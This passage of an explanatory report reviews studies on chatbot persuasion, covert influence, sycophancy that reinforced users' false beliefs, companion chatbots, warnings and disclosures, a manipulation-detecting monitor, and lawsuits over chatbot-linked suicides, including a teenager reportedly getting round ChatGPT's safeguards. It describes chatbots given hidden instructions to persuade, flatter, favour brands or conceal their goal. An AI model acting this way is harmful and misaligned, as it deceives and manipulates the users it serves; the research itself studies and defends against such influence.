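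They also tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. Giving a model information about the person, such as age, party and stated views, added only 0.43 points. Telling it to fill the conversation with facts and evidence worked much better, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as they could. Appeals to the person's moral values did worse than the simple instruction. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, similarly found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones.

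These results count against the popular fear that AI will win arguments by using information about each person's weak points. But the models had only a short profile of each person. Personal information might matter more in products that have more of it, such as a companion chatbot that may have months of private conversation, or a lender's assistant that can detect that a user's rent is due.

Small models can also be made persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Rules that cover only the biggest developers would therefore miss some persuasive models.

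*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a companion paper in *Nature* by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, reports tests of chatbots on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two or three points out of 100 (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the average effect of political advertisements in the two previous elections (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*). This doesn't mean that 4% of voters changed sides. The effects exceeded ten points on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where people probably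 had weaker opinions to begin with.

Chatbots now outdo skilled humans at persuading people in text conversations. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to research their topics in advance. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. The models averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

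### When persuasion works through facts

Changing someone's mind with relevant facts is rational persuasion, and a person who learns something true about a tax proposal is usually better off for it. Argyle's *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the two 2025 papers, describes a democratic ideal in which people weigh the evidence for several views and the better argument wins. Argyle adds that this works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions.

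Hackenburg and colleagues' fact-checking system rated 81% of the chatbots' claims in their 2025 experiments as accurate, but the chatbots tended to be least accurate under the most persuasive settings. When told to focus on information, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to stick to facts.

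The models don't seem to have persuaded people by making false claims. When the 2025 team told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, a senior author of both papers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A plausible explanation for the false claims is that a model told to produce many facts runs out of good ones. If so, a chatbot could be much more accurate and still persuade nearly as well.

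Users are in a poor position to demand this accuracy. In the contest with human experts, the AI models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. Whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. Even if each claim is simple, making more claims than people have time to check seems close to giving the incomprehensible reasons that El-Sayed and colleagues exclude from rational persuasion.

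True statements can also mislead by omission, as Rand points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). A borrower could check every fact her lender's assistant gave her about its loan and still not learn that her garage accepts instalments.

One-sided argument is normal in politics and in court. Few people call a defence lawyer manipulative for leaving out the prosecution's evidence, because the jury knows whom the lawyer represents. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), so those chats were closer to open campaigning than to manipulation. If people believed an assistant was impartial, the same selection of facts would be manipulative.

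Facts also explain changes in opinion better than changes in behaviour. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), nearly 15,000 British adults took part in two experiments, and many of them talked to a chatbot that asked them to sign a real petition. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Telling the chatbot to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but produced the fewest signatures of eight approaches. The approach that produced the most signatures let the model combine several tactics, including emotional appeals and building up from small commitments.

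Most of the effect on behaviour came from people who already sympathised with the cause, which makes the results less alarming. But a commercial chatbot could also get people to act on an existing inclination, such as a customer who is half inclined to borrow and would otherwise have taken time to think about it.

### Hidden persuasion in everyday use

The effects of a single conversation shrink with time.

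| What the chatbot argued for | Effect straight after the chat | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| A US presidential candidate | 2–3 points out of 100 | About a third left after a month |
| A British policy | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 points after five to ten months |
| A donation to Save the Children | 21 pence more from a £1 bonus | No detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months |

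These figures can support arguments both for and against regulation. Most of the influence disappears without regulation, but a donation or a signed loan agreement remains. A company that talks to its users every day could also repeat the message.

In survey experiments, the persuasive conversation always takes place, because participants are there to have it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that could argue its case only when an opportunity arose. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and gave it to 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. Over the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone)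 whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an ordinary assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive chat about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the single open chat moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote in an imaginary referendum. The open chat changed the result by 21 percentage points, and the hidden persuasion changed it by 1 point, which was too little to distinguish from no effect.

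The assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. When the assistant did mention basic income, its sentences on the subject totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat.

Timing explains part of the tenfold gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open chat immediately, but a hidden remark might have been weeks old. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, the hidden persuasion had an effect of 0.099. That figure is tentative because these people weren't a random group, but it is still less than a third of the open chat's effect.

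The persuasion was also not completely hidden. People with the persuasive assistant rated it as slightly more biased than the other group rated theirs, and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. However, the two groups trusted their assistants equally and sent about the same number of messages during the experiment. A company with a persuasive assistant might therefore lose some customers, but probably not quickly.

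This study is the strongest evidence for the view that everyday influence is weak. It tested only one low-profile issue and a cautious instruction, and a company that trained its model to persuade might do better. But the researchers chose the issue because opinions on it should be easy to change, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. Even a 1-point effect, if real, would amount to 100,000 votes among ten million voters who used the same chatbot, which could decide a close election.

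The result applies much less to an assistant that sells things. Politics seldom comes up in ordinary chats. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that elections and voting accounted for about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. But a customer who asks her lender how to pay for a car repair has raised the subject herself, so the assistant doesn't have to wait for it to come up, and neither did the e-book chatbots.

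### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

Persuasion experiments test planned influence, whereas *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harm in conversations that people had for their own reasons. The researchers, two of them at Anthropic, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, to find those that could leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgements to the AI or act against their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the person did next.

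Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude repeatedly agreed with users that relatives or an intelligence agency were spying on them, and treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software.

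The study also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, people appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, they had acted in ways that didn't reflect their values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These rates probably understate the problem, because people who regret a decision may never return to tell the chatbot.

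Claude seldom invented the false beliefs. More often it agreed with something the user already suspected, and the user came back with a bigger claim. Most of these people were asking for agreement, so one could fairly argue that they bear some responsibility. But someone who believes the police are stalking her is in a poor position to judge Claude's answer, and Anthropic can change how Claude responds to her.

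User ratings would not have revealed the problem. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, even when the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings fell below average when people had acted on Claude's advice or moral judgements against their own values, probably because many of them already regretted it. The higher ratings are consistent with the sycophancy experiments, in which people preferred the chatbot that took their side.

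Sharma and colleagues studied a single company's product and used an Anthropic model to grade the conversations. The model's ratings were within one severity level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, which is good but leaves room for error in such rare categories. The study can't show what the same people would have believed without Claude. Its figures are best read as rough estimates of how often a conversation goes badly wrong.

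### Loneliness and companion chatbots

Evidence about loneliness is harder to interpret. In a 2025 trial, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT for four weeks and gave them different kinds of topics to discuss. Differences between the groups were small and mixed. People who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence on it and less contact with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, and no group went without a chatbot, so the trial doesn't show that heavy use made people lonelier.

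A much larger Gallup survey is also purely correlational. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that the survey covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and that 33% of them had used AI as a companion. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers wrote that they could not tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains the link. For example, a teenager who has just moved to a new town might be lonely and talk to a chatbot for the same reason.

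Other answers suggest that widespread damage to friendships is less likely. About 93% of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those with an AI companion must have had one too. In most countries, people more often rated their AI companionship medium than high or low. These overall figures could still hide serious harm to a small group, such as people with no one else to talk to.

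To learn whether AI companions cause loneliness, regulators would need a trial that randomly varies how much people use them, or whether they use them at all. Companies could run a version of this trial by testing a design that encourages shorter chats and tracking users' wellbeing as well as their activity.

### A rare harm at a billion users

Rates like Sharma and colleagues' look negligible for an individual and enormous for a company. Suppose a chatbot has a billion weekly users, fewer than OpenAI reports for ChatGPT, and each has five conversations a week. If 0.076% of those conversations carry a severe risk of false beliefs, the weekly total is:

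5,000,000,000 × 0.00076 = 3,800,000 conversations

The 3.8 million figure counts conversations rather than people harmed, and someone with a growing delusion may return many times. If each affected person has ten such conversations a week, the total is 380,000 people, or about one user in 2,600. Because the cases are so rare, small grading errors can also change the count a great deal. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,500, more than half of the 3.8 million would be false alarms. On the other hand, the rate could be higher for a chatbot that people use mainly for personal advice, because about 40% of the Claude conversations were about software, where problems are unusual.

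Even if the calculation is far off, it helps explain why users and companies can see the same product so differently. If the risky conversations were spread evenly, a person with five chats a week would have one about every five years. She could reasonably conclude from her own experience that the chatbot was safe, while the company could find thousands of examples every day if it looked.

Benefits also grow with scale, and so does the harm from a badly designed safeguard. In this example, a safeguard that made 1% of ordinary conversations worse would affect 50 million a week, about 13 for every risky conversation. A narrow change, such as training the model not to agree when a user says strangers are spying on them, could prevent much of the harm while affecting very few other users.

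## Whether warnings, labels and training protect users

Defenders of user responsibility want people to handle everyday AI influence themselves, without waiting for companies to retrain their models. This is realistic only if people can learn to resist without too great a burden. Experiments published in 2026 offer more support for this idea than the e-book study, in which "Sponsored" labels failed. However, the disclosure with the largest measured effect relied on information that only the operator has.

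### Recognising persuasion and practising against it

Persuasion knowledge is what people know about other people's attempts to influence them. In 1994, Marian Friestad and Peter Wright argued in a consumer research journal that people who recognise such an attempt become more critical and start to look for motives and weak points. For example, a shopper who learns that a salesman earns a commission on one brand of washing machine will be more critical of his praise for it. On this theory, a disclosure helps only if it reveals something about the speaker's purpose that people haven't already guessed.

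Inoculation aims to build resistance before people encounter manipulation. The psychologist William McGuire proposed it in 1961 by analogy with vaccination, thinking that people who practise answering a weakened argument would cope better with the full-strength version. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) describes how researchers have used the idea against online misinformation, under the name "prebunking". In the game *Bad News*, players write misleading content. Researchers also ran 90-second videos about manipulation as YouTube advertisements, which reached about 5.4 million people at roughly five cents a view. Viewers became better at identifying manipulative content.

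Komissarov, who teaches courses on AI, argues that students learn to check a chatbot properly only after it has fooled them, and that a lecture about its errors is a weak substitute. Komissarov has not yet tested this hypothesis.

Learning to spot manipulation does not always make people better at judging what is true. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 7,286 participants in which inoculation helped people recognise emotional manipulation, but helped them tell true claims from false ones only when the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy.

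### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to tell people they are interacting with an AI, which is known as identity disclosure. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the notice must come no later than the first interaction, and a company can leave it out if the use of AI is obvious. The Commission expects the transparency rules to help people make informed decisions and to reduce impersonation, fraud and manipulation.

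Article 50 does not require intent disclosure, which would tell users what the AI has been instructed to get them to do. Its other duties cover uses such as deepfakes and emotion recognition. If the woman with the car repair lived in Europe, Article 50 would entitle her to know that her lender's assistant was an AI, but not that the lender had told it to promote a loan.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared the two kinds of disclosure in the week before the rule took effect. They asked 1,500 British adults to rate a political proposal, discuss it with a chatbot that represented a campaign for it, and rate it again. The chatbot ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and followed the most persuasive fact-based instructions from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. It behaved the same way for everyone, and only the information on the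 participant's screen varied.

| What participants saw | Shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A card and banner saying that they were chatting with an AI | 13.1 points |
| The same, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, and the experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Nearly 98% of the people who saw only that label remembered it. They didn't need it, because at least 98% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, correctly said they had talked to an AI.

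*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which labels naming an AI or a human as the author did not significantly change how much written messages about public policy moved readers' views. The messages moved those views by 9.74 points on average, and almost 95% of the people who saw a label believed it.

An AI label offers almost no protection against persuasion by a chatbot that everyone already recognises as one. Identity disclosure may still be useful when people can't tell, for instance if a sales agent sounds human. Article 50 is also meant to prevent impersonation, which neither experiment tested.

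### Telling people what the AI has instructions to do

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, telling participants that the chatbot intended to persuade them halved its effect. Before the chat, they read which position the chatbot would argue for and saw its actual instructions, including one not to reveal its goal. During the chat, a banner reminded them that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion.

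These participants reported looking for flaws in the chatbot's arguments more than the others did, and they rated the conversation as more manipulative. Both results fit the theory of persuasion knowledge. The participants were not noticeably angrier, and they didn't leave the chat sooner. The estimated effect of the disclosure was in the same direction for all 60 proposals.

This is good evidence that people can resist an AI system when they know what it is for. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the chatbot's position, method and secrecy together, so their results can't show which of these mattered. The secrecy may have done the most to put people on guard, and a company that openly disclosed its chatbot's purpose would have no secrecy to reveal. Some participants may also have reported a smaller change of opinion to avoid looking gullible.

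### A warning that fits any chatbot

A warning can help even if it doesn't reveal a particular chatbot's instructions. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in one experiment and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the other. Some first read a short warning that language models can give one-sided information and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

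Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by about 48%. They did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI as a whole, which fell by less than one point out of 100. A warning that made people distrust every chatbot would also lead them to dismiss useful advice.

The percentage makes the benefit sound larger than it was. The warnings reduced the change by about 2 points out of 100, compared with nearly 7 for Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent disclosure. The chatbots also argued against nearly everyone's starting position, so some of the change may have come from people with extreme first answers drifting back towards the middle. That makes the percentage less certain, but it doesn't undermine the comparison between people who saw a warning and those who didn't.

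In the Grok experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take. This made no detectable difference, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. If a general warning works as well as a specific one, a school, browser maker or developer could provide it without the operator's help, which would be a strong argument for leaving protection to users.

However, the participants had an easier task than most users would, because they read the warning just before a chat in which the AI was certain to try to persuade them. In everyday use, attempts at influence are more scattered. In Velez and colleagues' study, a user would have had to stay alert through about 28 ordinary conversations for each one in which the assistant brought up basic income.

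### Alerts during the conversation

A tool that monitors the chat could spare people this effort by warning them only when something looks wrong. *AI Watchdog* tested a cartoon dog that sits beside the chat and barks when a separate language model detects manipulation. The researchers asked 150 Americans to use a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and research a work presentation. They instructed the chatbot to manipulate participants at ten points, for example by flattering them, favouring a brand or claiming human memories.

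The researchers compared five groups of 30 people.

| Protection | How often people followed manipulative suggestions |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| A briefing on the tactics before the chat | 60.0% |
| The briefing, plus writing a manipulative message | 59.3% |
| Alerts that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alerts that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable alerts produced a statistically significant reduction. In one decision between two real hotels, the chatbot effusively praised the one that had worse ratings and cost more. Half of the people without protection chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who got dismissable alerts. The briefings, which were the closest thing to inoculation, may also have helped, because a study this small could easily miss a 12-point benefit.

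These results don't fit well with the theory that people resist persuasion because they recognise it. Participants could flag any message that seemed manipulative, but 80% never flagged one of the scripted manipulations. People who got the dismissable alerts flagged hardly more than people with no protection, and they reported no greater awareness of manipulation afterwards. Perhaps the alerts just made them hesitate. If so, the alerts might also have put them off good suggestions. The table would not show this because it covers only manipulative ones.

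The tool also gave false alarms. On average, about four of the 13 dismissable alerts each person received came at points where the researchers had not planned any manipulation. *AI Watchdog* cites research showing that people gradually stop noticing repeated warnings, and false alarms would probably speed this up. The researchers also acknowledge that a company with the wrong incentives could use such a tool to steer people itself. They recommend independent audits and running the tool on the user's own device so that private conversations stay there.

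### Fifteen minutes as a language model

Training might prepare people for chatbots that carry no warning. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLMimic, a 15-minute game in which people play a language model in training. Players predict the next word, imitate sample answers, and choose between replies to earn a reward. Some of the examples show how models pick up stereotypes and use emotional appeals.

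The researchers assigned 274 American adults to play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. Each person then used one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money without naming a cause, and one recommended hotels and labeled some of them "Featured".

The game reduced by 42% the odds that a chatbot would persuade someone. If a chatbot persuaded 50 out of 100 untrained people, the odds would be 50 to 50, or 1. Reducing those odds by 42% gives 0.58, so the chatbot would persuade about 37 out of 100 people who had played the game.

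That reduction in the odds would be worth a 15-minute lesson, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 65%. Participants also knew that they would not lose real money. Fan and colleagues tested people immediately after the lesson, so their study doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

Players rated their understanding of AI higher than video watchers rated theirs, but this difference did not explain why the players were harder to persuade. A school that judges its AI lessons by asking pupils how much they learned could therefore be misled.

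### Why the "Sponsored" labels did so little

In the e-book experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels removed only about a sixth of the increase in sponsored choices that the persuasive chatbot produced over the neutral one. Chance alone is unlikely to explain why this result differs from those of the political experiments. Halving the effect would have lowered the share of sponsored choices by about 17 percentage points, and the e-book experiment was large enough to detect a difference of around ten.

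One possible explanation is that people guard their political opinions more carefully than their choice of novel. But warnings can also work for purchases, as the hotel decision in *AI Watchdog* suggests. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites a study by Farmer and Harding in which clear signs of a profit motive could reduce how much people would pay for products an AI recommended.

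Warnings have also failed on political topics. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, studied 2,582 people who wrote about social questions while an AI suggested how to finish their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and the writers' own opinions moved towards it. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor explaining it immediately afterwards reduced the shift, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. People may find it harder to argue against a sentence they have already accepted as their own.

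A second explanation is that a "Sponsored" label describes a product's status but not the chatbot's intent to play down every other book. When Salvi and colleagues explained the purpose of the experiment at the end, people who had seen the labels gave up their books about as often as people who had not. This suggests that they learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels. But the warning had already given them some information about the chatbot's intent. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants read the instructions themselves, which may have made the intent harder to ignore.

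Existing opinions could matter too, since someone who already opposes a tax has arguments ready, while few people have arguments against a novel they have never heard of. But if this were the main reason, disclosing intent should have worked better on people who disliked the proposal from the start, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that it did.

The results may depend on whether people can check the chatbot's claims against another source. In *AI Watchdog*, participants could follow a link to each hotel's Google listing. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books online, so those who distrusted the chatbot had little other information to judge by. No experiment has compared these conditions directly, but this explanation fits both results better than the difference between politics and shopping does.

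*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that adding about 20 words to the user's message to request a comparison table eliminated the bias towards sponsored products in all twelve models tested, except when the sponsored products were harmful. If this is right, people may benefit more from a habit of comparing options than from general suspicion. The study tested models, so it doesn't show how many people would remember to ask. For a woman who needs to pay for a car repair, though, a table comparing her lender's loan with the garage's instalment plan would show the information that the lender's hidden instruction was meant to play down.

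### Resistance to good advice

A person who has learned to resist a chatbot may also resist it when it is right. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one popular economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then tried to correct the belief in a short conversation.

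ChatGPT's corrections usually worked, but telling participants that it was biased against their political party reduced the change in belief by 28%. Among people who had held their belief strongly, 34.4% of those who didn't see this message completely reversed it, compared with 22.1% of those who did. Participants who saw the message also argued more and trusted AI less afterwards. A politician could use the same kind of message to keep supporters from listening to accurate information.

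LLMimic may have a similar drawback, since players were also less likely to give to Save the Children, although that group was too small for a firm conclusion. Warnings about a chatbot's actual instructions seem less likely to have this effect, because they give people no reason to distrust an assistant that has no hidden goal. Such warnings are therefore better than general suspicion, even if both reduce persuasion equally.

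### Who has to provide the warning

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot moved people by 6.3 points even when its intent was disclosed. That is acceptable if the user wants to hear the campaign's case, but much less so if an assistant is selling expensive loans to people who are afraid of eviction. The researchers also point out that the disclosure's effect may weaken once people have seen it many times. Many users already click through cookie notices without reading them.

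Intent disclosure also requires an honest operator. The lender would have to tell customers something like "We have told this assistant to present our QuickCash loan as your best option when you are short of money." In the experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. An honest lender could therefore lose customers to a vaguer rival, which gives it good reason to write "Our assistant may mention our products" instead.

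Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that intent disclosures should be binding and open to audit. They suggest building on the EU's rules for political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsors and explain how they use any personal data to target people. A lender's customer could then judge better for herself, but only because a regulator had forced the lender to give her the facts and could check them. General warnings and training are worth having because they don't depend on the operator disclosing anything, but they can't tell her which of her conversations to distrust.

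All of these experiments tested adults, so they are a poor guide to how children would respond. Parental controls don't require a child to recognise manipulation, but they too rely on accurate information. J.F.'s parents discovered that their controls had let Character.AI through because it had a low age rating. Settings that turn off addictive features help only the families that use them.

Intent disclosure would not have helped with the lender's original assistant either, which learned its line about eviction in training. An honest lender could have published its entire system prompt without revealing the problem. The lender would have had to test the assistant to find out what it was doing before it could warn customers.

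## Who is liable: the misuse defence in court

When a company skips such a test and someone comes to harm, a court may have to decide whether the company should have known better. American courts now have dozens of cases against chatbot companies, most about suicides, delusions or violence. Reports about these cases often blur allegations, rulings and settlements. An allegation is what one side says happened. A ruling decides a point of law, often only whether a case may continue. A settlement ends a case by agreement, usually without a finding about who was right.

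### What an injured person has to prove

Suppose a man falls off a ladder and sues its maker. A design defect is a fault in the product's plan, so every copy has it. If the ladder folds under a heavy person, its design is defective even if the factory built it perfectly. Failure to warn means the maker left out information people needed, such as a weight limit. Negligence means carelessness, such as never testing the ladder under load.

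Claims about defective products often fall under strict liability, so the man doesn't have to prove carelessness, but he still has to prove that the defect caused his injury. If he fell because he fainted, the faulty hinge didn't cause it, although a defect can be one cause among several.

Under comparative fault, the jury divides the blame. If it puts the man's losses at $1 million and finds him 30% at fault for standing on the top step, he would receive $700,000 in most American states.

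Misuse can be a more powerful defence because it can excuse the maker completely. But in much of product-liability law, it excuses the maker only if they could not reasonably have foreseen the misuse. People often stand on the top step of a ladder, so a maker should design for that even if a label forbids it. The maker has a much better defence against someone who used the ladder as a bridge between two roofs.

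### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August for wrongful death, design defects and failure to warn. They allege that GPT-4o discouraged him from seeking mental health help (1001rss, *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*). In a strict product liability claim, they argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). Their lawyers also promised to prove that OpenAI rushed the chatbot to market to make billions (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*).

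The parents' lawsuit alleges in part that the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for the model, required GPT-4o to refuse requests about self-harm and offer crisis resources, but also to "assume best intentions" and not ask users to clarify what they intended. Other families' lawyers alleged a broader set of defects in the petition that led to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), which covered the Raines' case and seven others. These defects include a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, a habit of prolonging conversations, and round-the-clock availability that could replace human relationships.

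OpenAI answered on 25 November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT caused the death and argued that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". It pointed out that its terms bar people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and bar everyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. The terms also state that use of ChatGPT is "at your sole risk".

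The company's argument about causation relies on Adam's messages. According to OpenAI's filing, as reported by Carrier Management, he told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times, and that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company wrote that the parents' complaint had quoted selectively from the chats and that the court needed the full picture.

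Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, called the filing "disturbing". He said OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". He also said that OpenAI had twice changed the Model Spec to require ChatGPT to take part in conversations about self-harm, and that the company had no explanation for the chatbot's replies in the last hours of Adam's life.

### Whether a forbidden use can be foreseeable

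Of the five kinds of use in OpenAI's answer, "unforeseeable" matters most under the ordinary misuse rule. Banning a use in a company's terms makes it unauthorised but not unforeseeable, and may even suggest that the company expected some people to try it.

The parents seem to have the better argument on this point. OpenAI had rules for conversations about self-harm and says it tested the model's handling of mental health, so it knew such conversations would happen. A company with hundreds of millions of users should also expect some of them to be suicidal, and some of those to be teenagers.

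OpenAI can reply that it foresaw the danger and took precautions, which Adam deliberately bypassed. A ladder maker has a stronger misuse defence if the user removed a safety catch than if the ladder never had one. However, Adam's parents say that he bypassed the warnings easily. If so, this was foreseeable too, and a jury might conclude that the safeguards were inadequate.

Both sides can use the 100 referrals as evidence. OpenAI can argue that its built-in safeguard worked many times, while the plaintiffs can argue that the software repeatedly detected a teenager in danger and then continued the conversation. Continuing was not necessarily wrong, because someone in crisis may be safer talking than facing a refusal. The jury would have to judge what the chatbot said between the referrals.

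Causation is probably the parents' greatest difficulty. They would have to connect the alleged defects to the death of a son who had been at risk for years, and nobody can observe what he would have done without ChatGPT. But his history doesn't rule out ChatGPT as a contributing cause and may have made him more susceptible to what the chatbot told him.

In October 2026, a Lebanese father sued OpenAI in the same court over the death of his 15-year-old son. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says the son had no history of mental health problems. If that is true, OpenAI could not rely on an earlier illness to dispute causation, so this case could test the issue differently.

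### Where the case stands

In February 2026, a judge ordered that the Raines' suit be coordinated with 11 others and paused all of them until a new judge took over. OpenAI supported coordination, and the Raines opposed it. The order concerned only how to manage the cases.

The group of lawsuits has kept growing. At a July hearing, plaintiffs' lawyers said the number of suits could soon double from about two dozen to 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, as MLex reported in *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

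Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 coordinated suits by 1 December, and that a central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If the court agrees, the families would lose strict liability and have to rely on claims such as negligence.

Courts have split on this question in social media cases. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) contrasts a California court that considered Facebook to be more like a service with a federal court that examined each disputed feature separately. The second approach suits chatbots better. People may use ChatGPT as they would a tutor, but its memory and its tendency to agree are features that OpenAI builds once and supplies to everyone.

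Even if ChatGPT is a product, its design may be hard to challenge in court. A plaintiff in a design case often has to describe a safer alternative. The National Law Review quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses one word over another. That makes it difficult to trace a particular reply to a particular design decision. Plaintiffs can still challenge decisions that people made, such as what the model remembers, which replies its training rewards, and which assumptions its written rules require. OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o when an update proved too flattering, so safer alternatives can exist.

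### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most important early ruling came from Florida. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google over the suicide of her son, who had formed a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. On 21 May 2025, the court refused to dismiss most of the case (Tech Policy Press, 2025). At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether the law would then allow her to sue, so the court did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death.

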